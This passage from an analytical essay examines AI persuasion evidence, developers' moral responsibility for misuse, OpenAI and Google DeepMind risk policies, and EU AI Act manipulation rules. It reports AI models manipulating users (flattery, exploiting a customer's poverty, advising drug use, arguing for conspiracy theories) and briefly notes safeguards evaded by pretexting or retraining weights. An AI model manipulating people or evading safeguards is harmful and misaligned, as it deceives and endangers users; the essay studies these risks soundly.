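A likely reason is that most people got very little of the covert argument. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. In its simplest form,

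average effect = share of people who receive the argument × effect on those who receive it

If the covert argument was as convincing as the open conversation to those who received it, then about 9% of people received it (0.034 ÷ 0.36). Alternatively, everyone may have received a few weak remarks. Either explanation could produce the two averages, and both fit the finding that persuasion depends on the number of claims. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gives it no opening to discuss economic policy, and a passing comment can't hold much evidence. Timing may also have contributed, since the open conversation came last and its effect had less time to fade.

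Influence operations seem to have gained little from secrecy. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), warning people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Pretending to be human may even make an AI less persuasive. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), every participant chatted with a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. The topics were light, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. If the same is true of politics, a chatbot loses some persuasive power by posing as a person.

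The experiments with debaters and conspiracy theories show how far a model can move someone who is paying attention. In Kalla's experiment, a chatbot slipped its views into ordinary use, and the result suggests that this may achieve little. That setup is closer to a company slanting its own product than to a foreign operation, which has to reach strangers through fake accounts. The experiment also covered only one economic policy, on which participants already had a view, and people may be easier to influence on a subject that is new to them.

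A field experiment on Reddit came closer to a real operation because undisclosed AI accounts argued with real users, but the researchers discontinued it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the accounts' tactics. Even a large effect would have been hard to generalise from, because people on that forum invite others to try to change their views.

### Whether persuasion or attention is scarce

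Researchers largely agree that models can persuade, but they disagree about what happens outside experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) studied seven leading models with 19,145 participants and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and others that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. That is a useful saving, but even if AI arguments cost almost nothing to produce, a campaign still has to find people willing to listen.

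Some campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 tried AI texting, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that in one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and only 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli also points to covert operations that had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

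Tadepalli's argument from the election result is weaker. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But an AI-generated advertisement is usually an ordinary advertisement that was cheaper to produce, so we can learn little from this spending about models that hold conversations. Too many other things also affect an election for a polling error to reveal a shift of a point or less in either direction.

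People who worry about AI persuasion can accept most of this and still expect trouble. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a campaign, company or state could replace professional persuaders with models, and that the developers of the best models could skew public debate by choosing which positions those models will argue for. Chatbots can also change opinions on candidates. PsyPost describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved American voters' support by nearly 4 points out of 100, well below the shifts on policy questions but more than advertisements typically achieve. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a company that slanted its own chatbot would already have an audience.

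On current evidence, the sceptics are right about covert operations that use fake accounts. The main problem for these operations is that few people read their posts, and a more persuasive model doesn't solve it. The worry is better founded where people already spend time with a model, such as on a popular chatbot or a companion app. An operator who could get strangers into long conversations would also be more dangerous than any in the published reports, and current models could hold those conversations.

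### What a developer can foresee

Developers of widely used models can now foresee that influence operators will use them, and roughly for what. The published cases repeatedly involve translation, promotional posts, invented personas, automation code and office work. Developers can also foresee that a model will argue for a false conspiracy theory on request if nobody has trained it to refuse, because three of the four newer models that Costello and colleagues tested did so in most conversations. They can act on this by running the same test before release.

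The size of the harm is harder to predict, but published figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose an operation texts a million voters and gets the same 1.7% response, or 17,000 people. Suppose also, generously, that all of them have conversations as effective as the open one in Kalla's experiment. A shift of 21 percentage points would change the answers of about 3,600 people, or fewer than 4 in every 1,000 voters contacted. If the effect then faded to about 14% of its original size, as it did in the experiments with debaters, around 500 would still have changed their answer months later. Most operations would do worse, because few people who reply stay for long. Repeated conversations might do better, but nobody has measured that for this kind of contact.

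If a company's own chatbot covertly tried to persuade 100 million users and had the 1 percentage point effect that Kalla found, a million people would change their answer. An outside operator can't normally do this, because it would need to control what the chatbot tells other users.

Averages also hide harm to particular people. Someone who is unsure about a conspiracy theory may end up much more convinced after talking for fifteen minutes with a model that argues for it. Dissidents can lose their accounts because of thousands of false complaints, even if no one is persuaded of anything. Developers can foresee both kinds of harm, but only the first depends on how persuasive their models are.

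## What developers owe when others misuse the skill

A developer can foresee that propagandists will use its model and still deny responsibility for what they do with it, on the grounds that the model is a neutral tool and only the operator is to blame. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes a version of this argument attributed to Noam Chomsky, which compares technology to a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull. Heyndels adds that developers can use the argument to evade responsibility.

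### Hammers, bridges and models

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that technology is value-neutral because, if objects contained moral values, we should be able to find the values in them. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* discusses Pitt's example of the low bridges over the Long Island parkways. The planner Robert Moses allegedly designed them to block buses so that Black passengers who relied on buses couldn't reach the beaches, though historians dispute the story. Pitt says we can find a bridge's height in its blueprint, but nobody can point to the racism there.

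Nobody can point to manipulation among the billions of numbers that make up a language model. Heyndels argues that researchers can still establish what an object does, including harm its makers never intended, as when a camera tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Researchers can also establish what a language model does. When Costello and colleagues told four models to argue for conspiracy theories, three usually did, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against them. Since all four had the same task, the difference came from the models.

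Miller suggests that a feature carries values, roughly, if a morally loaded function requires it and nothing else reasonably justifies including it. A general ability to argue well doesn't carry values by this test, because teachers and doctors need it too. A habit of inventing witnesses to win real arguments is harder to justify. Miller was writing about physical objects, but the test is just as useful for trained habits.

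David Morrow argues that technologies aren't always neutral, because they change how much money or effort people's options take, according to a discussion published by IEET, a technology think tank. Claude, for instance, made it easier to run more than 100 personas.

Developers can concede all this and still blame only the operator, because the best version of their argument depends on choice, not neutrality. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré identified two main principles people use to pick out the cause of a harm, one about abnormal events and one about human choices. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for both in psychology experiments. On the usual reading of the second principle, someone who freely and knowingly does harm is the cause of it, and whoever supplied the means only made it possible. For example, if a customer burns down a house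 with petrol, we blame the customer, not the garage that sold it.

This argument works best when the operator chose everything that made the act wrong, such as by ordering a model to invent evidence. But the wrongful part can also come from the model. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the airline's assistant used a customer's lack of money as a reason to take a voucher, though nobody had told it to. An airline with such an assistant would have freely chosen to promote vouchers but not to exploit poor customers, and it might not know that it was doing so. If training taught the model that tactic, the airline's choice can't relieve the developer of all responsibility for it. Grasso's *Upstream Dual-Use* explores the related idea that the dual-use problem begins with modelling and training choices rather than with deployment.

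Even when an operator chose every detail and caused the harm, others may also be at fault. A garage owner does wrong by selling petrol to a man who has just said he will burn down his neighbour's house, even though it is the man who commits the arson.

### The bartender

Several writers treat dual use as a case of double effect, because a developer intends a good use and foresees a bad one. Uniacke (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, thinks dual use fits double effect imperfectly. In a typical case of double effect, a driver whose brakes have failed swerves away from some children and towards one pedestrian. The harm to the pedestrian is direct, unavoidable and highly probable. In dual use, the harm depends on what somebody else decides later, and often nobody can say how likely it is.

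Uniacke nevertheless sees no reason in principle why double effect can't cover harm that comes through another person's choice. In one example, the Gestapo will torture a hostage unless I reveal where a Jewish family is hiding. In another, I take a job as a bartender knowing that, however careful I am, I will almost certainly serve someone who then drives drunk and may hurt somebody. As a bartender I supply the drink, whereas my silence doesn't give the Gestapo the means to torture anyone. Uniacke considers the bartender the closest of these cases to dual use.

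On Uniacke's account, I am responsible for another person's wrongdoing if I could reasonably foresee it and I gave them the means or the opportunity. "Responsible" means that I have to take the harm into account beforehand and be able to justify my part in it. Even if I have a good justification, I also have a duty to try to prevent the harm, and this duty is stronger than a bystander's because I made the harm possible.

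A developer of a widely used model meets both conditions, because the published cases make misuse foreseeable and the model writes the posts. By Kamm's test, the developer doesn't intend the propaganda if it would be just as happy with no propagandists among its users. This lack of intent helps make releasing the model permissible, but it doesn't remove the duty to prevent misuse. Similarly, a bartender who hopes nobody will drive drunk still has to stop serving a visibly drunk customer who is holding car keys.

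### What a developer should have seen coming

In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) apply a similar standard to civilian AI that ends up in conflicts, including disinformation campaigns. They hold developers responsible for uses that are reasonably foreseeable, even if nobody at the company foresaw them. If I throw a rock at someone's head, I can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. But I'm not at fault for a death I couldn't have foreseen, such as if a machine I had never heard of killed a stranger because I took ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds.

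Developers could read about the danger of propaganda well before the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) had a separate category for malicious uses, and the documentation for a language model in *Stronger Together* (2023) lists "Disinformation and influence operations" among the model's misuses.

Trusilo and Danks think developers can reduce or even remove this responsibility by taking three precautions. The first is to test how much a model adds to what people can already do, by comparing non-experts who use it with experts. For propaganda, that could mean checking whether students with the model can match professional campaigners. The second is to hide watermarks in the model and its outputs so that investigators can trace them. The third is to monitor for misuse and report it to a government-led clearinghouse.

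Trusilo and Danks imagine activists who find AI-written disinformation about an election and report it. A company recognises its hidden watermark in the text, works out that someone has adapted its model, restricts access and updates its tests. The company's response would help with the next operation more than the current one, since voters have already read the posts. Trusilo and Danks also acknowledge that people can remove watermarks from text fairly easily.

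They too quickly dismiss privacy objections to monitoring as an attempt to avoid responsibility, on the grounds that companies already make money from users' data. A company looking for propagandists has to examine a lot of political writing, most of it by people with every right to produce it. Those people still have an interest in privacy, even if the company has treated their privacy badly before.

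### Who can notice, and who can act

Testing for misuse requires some idea of what to look for. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel (2024) compares three accounts of where a technology's dual use comes from: its built-in properties, its users' intentions, and the social relationships through which people exchange and use it. Hähnel favours the social account but includes elements of the other two. An influence operation needs all three: a model that can argue, someone who wants to deceive people, and a platform that lets fake accounts reach them.

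Hähnel proposes classifying misuse by who misuses the technology, who suffers, and whether the risk is direct or higher-order. Higher-order risks come through further technologies that a system helps people create. Language models pose both kinds of risk. A propagandist who asks a model for posts creates a direct risk, while one who uses it to build another persuasion system creates a higher-order risk. The first model's developer may never see the second system's output.

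Different victims also need different protection. A developer that trains its model not to argue for falsehoods protects some readers, but not dissidents whom an operator silences with false complaints.

The classification is more useful for finding risks than for deciding what a developer owes, though Hähnel does say that liability should depend on how much someone took part and how predictable the damage was. When nobody knew to look for a danger, it is difficult to prevent, and a fast response matters more.

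In *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), Williams-Jones argues that researchers' intentions account for only a small part of their responsibility. Knowledge moves between organisations, and no single one controls what happens to it. Williams-Jones therefore asks who can notice a risk and whether they have the means to act on it.

Evidence of an influence operation is usually split between the AI developer and the platform where the content appears. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI could read the operators' Russian prompts, while Substack's readers saw only fluent English. A platform can see that accounts behave alike but not what their operators typed into a chatbot. If a developer bans an operator without telling the platform, the operator may keep running the accounts with another company's model.

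Williams-Jones also warns against using "dual use" as an accusation, which makes people less willing to speak. An engineer who expects blame for finding a dangerous skill has a reason not to test for it.

### Complicity without a shared purpose

These accounts help decide when a developer has to answer for misuse, but they are less help in deciding how much blame the developer deserves. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) define complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution can't be involuntary or accidental. The contributor must also know that the other person is doing wrong, and must know about their own contribution or be at fault for not knowing. They don't have to want the wrong to happen.

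The theory separates accomplices from partners. In a 2017 summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin explain that people who commit a wrong together each bear full responsibility for it, while someone who only overlooks a wrong may contribute nothing. An accomplice is in between, and how much they contributed depends on factors such as how close they were to the wrong, whether they could have undone their contribution, and how often they made it. Other factors, according to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, include how essential the contribution was and whether the accomplice helped plan the wrong.

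How essential a model was depends on what the operator used it for. The Burke Institute's operators mostly needed fluent English, so OpenAI's model helped them, but its persuasive skill added very little. Anyone who blames approval training for such an operation has to show that the operation needed what the training added.

Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, takes the stricter view that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are to blame whether or not they made a difference to it. This view applies to an employee who helps run a fake-account network that nobody reads. It is much less clear that selling a general-purpose model to the public counts as taking part in what each customer does.

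### Answerable for everything?

If makers are responsible for every foreseeable misuse of their products, they seem to be responsible for almost everything. A pen maker, for example, can foresee that somebody will use a pen to write a ransom note. Hähnel raises a similar worry about official lists of dual-use goods, which could end up including knives and computers if a potential for harm were enough to put an item on the list.

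Most makers can justify releasing a product despite foreseeable misuse, though. Cooks need sharp knives, and no practical change to a kitchen knife would prevent stabbings and still leave it able to cut meat. The developer of a language model has fewer excuses, because a model can refuse one request and fulfil the next. Makers who can foresee misuse must therefore be able to justify their decisions, and how good the justification is depends on what the available precautions would have prevented and what drawbacks they would have had.

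A more serious objection is that persuasion does a lot of good. Williams-Jones notes that people can use the same behavioural research to support public health campaigns or to manipulate public opinion. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories as into them. A developer that made its model worse at persuasion would weaken both abilities.

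Developers can often restrict misuse without removing the skill, as Costello and colleagues largely did by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. But that rule doesn't help when someone deceives readers about who is speaking. A sincere campaigner and a foreign operator posing as a local resident may ask for the same accurate leaflet against a new tax. The model can't distinguish between them using the text alone, so the developer has to look at how each account is used.

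Developers can also say that if they withheld a model, a competitor would supply one just as persuasive. In the same volume as Uniacke's chapter, Douglas shows how to take this into account. He imagines research with a 50% chance of saving 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000:

expected lives saved = 0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500

On these figures the scientist shouldn't do the research. But Douglas points out that someone else might do it anyway. If there is an 80% chance that someone else would, with the same risks, holding back still leads to an expected loss of 2,000 lives, and going ahead adds only 500. That makes the added harm smaller, but the research still isn't worthwhile. The excuse that someone else would do it is also weaker when every developer uses it, because each release makes the next one easier to excuse.

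### One operation, four developers

Suppose a contractor for a foreign government runs 200 fake accounts claiming that a measles vaccine causes infertility. When worried parents reply, a language model continues the conversation in private for as long as they will talk. A thousand parents do, and 50 of them decide against the vaccine. The operation and the harm stay the same, but the model could come from any of four companies:

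- The **persuasion company** trained its model to change people's minds and sells it to advertisers and charities.
- The **careful company** trained on human approval, expected some persuasive skill, tested for it and added safeguards. The contractor got past them by claiming to write practice conversations for nurses.
- The **idle company** trained in the same way and expected the same skill, but did nothing about it.
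- The **unlucky company** trained a model to translate technical manuals. It tested for persuasion by every known method and found none, but the contractor discovered an odd way of prompting that brought it out.

The table applies each theory to each company. Several of the verdicts go beyond anything the theorists themselves have said about chatbots.

| | Persuasion company | Careful company | Idle company | Unlucky company |
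|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tool | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Uniacke | Answerable; needs a strong justification and real efforts at prevention | Answerable, but probably justified | Answerable, and failed in its duty to prevent harm | Doesn't meet the conditions for being answerable |
| Trusilo and Danks | Responsible, unless it took precautions | Responsibility reduced, perhaps to nothing | Responsible | Not responsible, or not fully |
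| Hähnel | Liable for a predictable misuse of a skill it built | Less liable, because it managed a known risk | Liable for a known risk it left alone | Barely liable, but must respond fast |
| Williams-Jones | Knows the skill best, so must watch its customers | Acted on the risk, and must keep watching | Noticed the risk and didn't act | Must act once it notices |
| Lepora and Goodin | Complicit if it knew of such misuse or should have | Complicit slightly, if at all | Complicit | Not complicit |

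If we accept the neutral-tool argument, we have to judge the careful company and the idle company the same way. That is a good reason to reject it, because the companies differ in exactly the way parents would care about.

The persuasion company doesn't always deserve the most blame. It intended its model to persuade, but it didn't intend anyone to mislead parents about vaccines. If it checked who its customers were and penalised invented evidence in training, it may deserve less blame than the idle company, which never wanted a persuasive model but knew that it had one. If it ignored Wei and colleagues' results and rewarded only changes in belief, it deserves more blame than the idle company, because invented evidence would do the most harm in private conversations with trusting parents.

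The careful company learned more about the danger from its tests than the idle company did, and that shouldn't count against it. This is a problem for any theory that blames people for what they know. Lepora and Goodin avoid rewarding ignorance by treating culpable ignorance like knowledge. The careful company's safeguards also made the operation harder, though they failed to stop it. The company still has to close the gap the contractor found and tell the platform which accounts to look at.

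Others have published so much about misuse that few chatbot makers could now claim to be the unlucky company. Real companies do not fit neatly into the other categories either. Anthropic uncovered and disclosed the operation with more than 100 personas, as a careful company would, but its Claude Opus 4.6 readily promoted conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' tests.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

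The example so far leaves out what the companies can do after release. A company that hosts its model runs it on its own computers and answers each request, so it can watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model. It is like Uniacke's bartender, who can refuse the next drink. A company that publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, lets anyone run a copy. It is more like a shop that sells bottles, because it can't see how people use their copies or stop them.

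By Lepora and Goodin's measures, neither hosting a model nor publishing it always makes a developer more complicit. A host stays closer to the wrong than a publisher does and contributes again with every answer, whereas a publisher contributes only once. But a host can stop, while a publisher can't take the model back. Publishers therefore owe more care before release, and hosts owe care for as long as the service runs.

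The unlucky company's responsibility changes most over time. If it hosts its model and learns in the second week what the contractor is doing, it is no longer unlucky from that day, because it knowingly helps to write every further message to a parent. If it published the weights, it can warn platforms, withdraw the download and fix the next version, but the contractor keeps the old copy. Learning of the misuse later can't make the original release a knowing contribution.

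The careful company loses much of its defence if it publishes the model's weights. People who have the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, as Dalmiere and colleagues did. A company that knows how easily others can remove its safeguards can't count them as full protection. It should also test the model with its refusals removed, because a determined operator will use that version. The company in Trusilo and Danks's example also restricts access to its model, but that wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

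If the idle company is a publisher, its lack of control over the contractor is a weak excuse, because it chose to give up that control when it already knew about the skill. The persuasion company has the same problem if it is a publisher, because a publisher can't check who its customers are.

A publisher can attach a licence that forbids misuse. The documentation in *Stronger Together*, for example, points to the restrictions in the RAIL licence. Such a licence may influence ordinary businesses, but it is unlikely to stop a contractor who already runs 200 accounts under false names. A publisher that names influence operations as a misuse would also find it hard to claim later that it had not foreseen them.

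The argument that others would supply the skill anyway is stronger for some published models than for hosted ones. Smithson, also writing in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, describes "cat out of the bag" risks, where doing the research once creates the danger and repeating it usually adds little. If equally persuasive model weights are already available, publishing another set adds little to what propagandists can already do, but the first company to publish a much more persuasive model can't use this defence.

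Downloadable models also have benefits. Researchers can train them, which is how Williams and colleagues, Wei and colleagues and several other teams found problems with persuasion. Published weights also make people less dependent on a few companies. Those companies could slant their own chatbots, which may be a larger danger than fake accounts that few people read. On present evidence, persuasive skill alone is a weak reason to withhold a model's weights, but it is a good reason to test the model before publishing them.

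## Company policies and laws on manipulation that nobody intended

Since 2023, the largest AI developers have published policies that state which dangers they test for and how bad a result must be before they hold a model back. A dated policy is good evidence of what a company foresaw, because its staff wrote it before the harm occurred. It is weaker evidence of what a particular team foresaw, since the people who train a model may never have read it. The laws on manipulation also raise the question of how much a company's foresight or aims affect its liability.

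### Persuasion in OpenAI's risk policy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four dangers the company promised to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and models that act on their own. OpenAI reasoned that strongly persuasive content is rare because it takes people a lot of work, whereas a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. The framework set four levels of risk for persuasion.

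| Level | The model's persuasion matches | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person | Help for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

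OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion in 2024. The models that later beat champion debaters were clearly more persuasive than a random person, but it's hard to say whether they reached "high", because the comparison for that level is a country-wide change agent, who has an audience as well as good arguments. Most covert operations lack an audience.

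The policy shows that OpenAI foresaw propagandists and fraudsters using a persuasive model, in enough detail to plan tests and a limit on release. The policy is much weaker evidence that OpenAI foresaw the effects of training on approval, because its description of persuasion doesn't mention users' ratings or flattery.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without saying which ones it failed, and that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion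 through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of conversations, so it can hardly have failed OpenAI's criteria for being unmeasurable. It most likely failed on severity. It also does badly on the last criterion, because its effects often fade and corrections can undo them. Whether persuasion is "net new" is less clear. Campaigns could always hire persuaders, but OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it at that cost, and cost was OpenAI's original worry.

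In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe said OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category". That objection is hard to answer, because OpenAI created the research category for dangers that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Failing the criteria therefore doesn't explain why persuasion was left out.

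OpenAI released its flattering ChatGPT update about ten days later, and Georgetown Law lists the policy change among the events that led up to it. The old category might not have helped, because it concerned how well a model changes people's beliefs, and the update mostly flattered people about beliefs they already had. In the new policy, OpenAI also wrote that it continued to study its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. So the company knew of this kind of risk before the update, even if the team behind the update did not have it in mind.

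OpenAI examined the danger that its models would be misused for persuasion and decided it fell below its threshold, so it can't later describe such misuse as a surprise. That doesn't make the decision reckless, because OpenAI kept other measures in place and had a reason for setting the threshold high.

### What OpenAI tests in 2026

Persuasion returned to OpenAI's published risk policies in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation". OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

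OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and defines three tiers of capability for each, but does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Monitoring is a reasonable way to deal with influence operations. OpenAI caught the Burke Institute's operators by what they did with their accounts, and no test of the model could have identified them. Monitoring works less well for habits that a model picks up in training, because they come to light only after they have harmed users. A company also can't monitor models whose weights it has published. Testing before release can be informative too, as Costello and colleagues' comparison of four models showed.

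The original policy is also changing, for other reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise the Preparedness Framework after a security incident and signs of dangerous hacking ability in an upcoming model. The document did not mention persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* assessed that model and still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

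OpenAI now tests new models for sycophancy and emotional reliance. Its safety summary for GPT-6 Astra also reports how the model handles harmful requests and users under 18. The sycophancy and reliance tests are more useful for studying the effects of approval training than the 2023 scale was, because they measure how a model treats its own users.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, according to its list of versions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The threshold concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

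Under the latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then set each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Each threshold is therefore a written record that the company has foreseen a particular way a model could lead to harm.

Google DeepMind treats manipulation only as a form of misuse, which it defines as a "threat actor" using a model to cause harm. Its separate category for misaligned models, which act against their developers' wishes, focuses on stealth, awareness of their situation and the ability to do AI research. A chatbot that learned from thumbs-ups to encourage gamblers fits neither category well, because no threat actor is involved and the chatbot needs no stealth.

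Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the threshold using El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process harms, which damage a person's ability to decide for themselves, and outcome harms, such as financial loss or damage to democracy. It counts only outcome harms. Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models, and it stayed below the level that triggers an alert.

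That result didn't mean that the model would refuse to manipulate. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested several companies' models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* and found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request for persuasion, including on radicalisation, without having to be tricked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never agreed on the most extreme topics. Google, which had a formal threshold, therefore had a much more compliant model than OpenAI, which had dropped the category. This suggests that a company's risk policy is evidence of what it foresaw, but poor evidence of how its models behave.

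Google DeepMind (2026) has since described research that also measures propensity, meaning how often a model attempts manipulation. For manipulation that nobody intended, this is more useful than measuring how well it works.

Both companies also let themselves use the excuse that a competitor would supply the skill anyway. Google DeepMind may treat a release as adding little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI may lower its safeguards for a danger it tracks after a competitor's release, but only if it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than that competitor. OpenAI's conditions are better because they make it harder for companies to use each other as an excuse.

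### The European ban, clause by clause

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that manipulate people in certain harmful ways. Companies that break it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Chang and colleagues read the ban as covering systems that manipulate people unintentionally. That reading is broadly right, although the word "purposefully" in the article complicates it.

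In a study by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot advised a simulated user named Pedro to take methamphetamine. Suppose a company sold that chatbot and a real user followed similar advice. The company had trained it on thumbs-up ratings and wanted only satisfied customers.

A regulator would first have to show that the AI system used a banned technique. The article covers subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Nobody at the company had chosen a manipulative technique, so its lawyers would argue that the ban doesn't apply.

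The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 largely rule out that argument. They cover techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that objectively aim to do so. They accept that a system can manipulate people without its provider intending this, for example because the model has learned to exploit reinforcement learning from human feedback. Carroll and colleagues warned about this training problem in 2023. However, the guidelines don't bind courts, and a judge could still decide that "purposefully" requires someone to have intended the manipulation.

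The next clause requires that the system have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort behaviour. Lawmakers replaced that phrase, so an effect is now enough for this part of the test. Chang and colleagues base their reading on this clause, while the argument about purpose concerns the previous one.

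The distortion must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This is harder to prove, because the user was already considering the drug and the company could say that he would have taken it anyway. A regulator could answer with the kind of comparison that Williams and colleagues made, in which the same model gave a less dependent version of Pedro the opposite advice. That would show how the user's dependence changed the model's advice, but it couldn't prove what this man would otherwise have done.

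Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the user or someone else. Drug use by someone trying to stop would qualify, but ChatGPT's praise for a soggy cereal cafe would not, unless perhaps the user had put his savings into the cafe. The case of the airline assistant that steered a hard-up customer away from a refund probably wouldn't qualify either. Ordinary EU consumer law suits that case better because it doesn't require significant harm.

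Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a provider need not have intended the significant harm. But it also says that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider couldn't control and may not have been able to foresee. This qualification is odd, because the rule covers a system that has the effect of distorting behaviour even if nobody intended it. The sensible reading is that it protects companies from blame for events that had little to do with their system, so a company couldn't use it to excuse distortion that came from its own reward signal.

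The guidelines give an example similar to Pedro's case. A provider builds a well-being chatbot to support healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them into dangerous exercise. If the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and be seriously harmed, the ban applies even though the provider wanted neither the behaviour nor the harm.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It uses the same wording about objective or effect but leaves out "purposefully", which makes it easier for a regulator to use when the victim belongs to one of those groups. It wouldn't obviously cover someone whose only vulnerability is trusting the chatbot too much.

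When deciding the size of a fine, the authorities must still consider whether a company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The main package of amendments to the Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly sought to delay and simplify other obligations and did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(a).

### The code of practice

The ban applies to harmful systems. A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks before anything goes wrong. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

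The code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Companies must find out whether their models are persuasive even if they never intended them to be.

The description in OpenAI's governance framework is narrower. It covers distorting behaviour but not beliefs, and its examples are all coordinated campaigns, not personalised targeting or long conversations. A chatbot that slowly talks many separate users into false beliefs fits the code's description better than OpenAI's. Manipulation also rarely happens as a single incident, while OpenAI's wider definition of systemic risk covers only severe harm, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than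 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

The code therefore requires a company to look for the risk of manipulation, which the ban does not. A company that has assessed this risk can no longer say that it never thought of it. But if OpenAI can satisfy the code mainly by monitoring after release, it may learn of manipulative behavior only after that behavior has reached its users.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

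The United States has no general ban like the EU's, so much of the legal argument there is about compensation. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users psychologically dependent and cut short its safety testing to release it ahead of a competitor. In October their lawyers changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, saying that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about self-harm.

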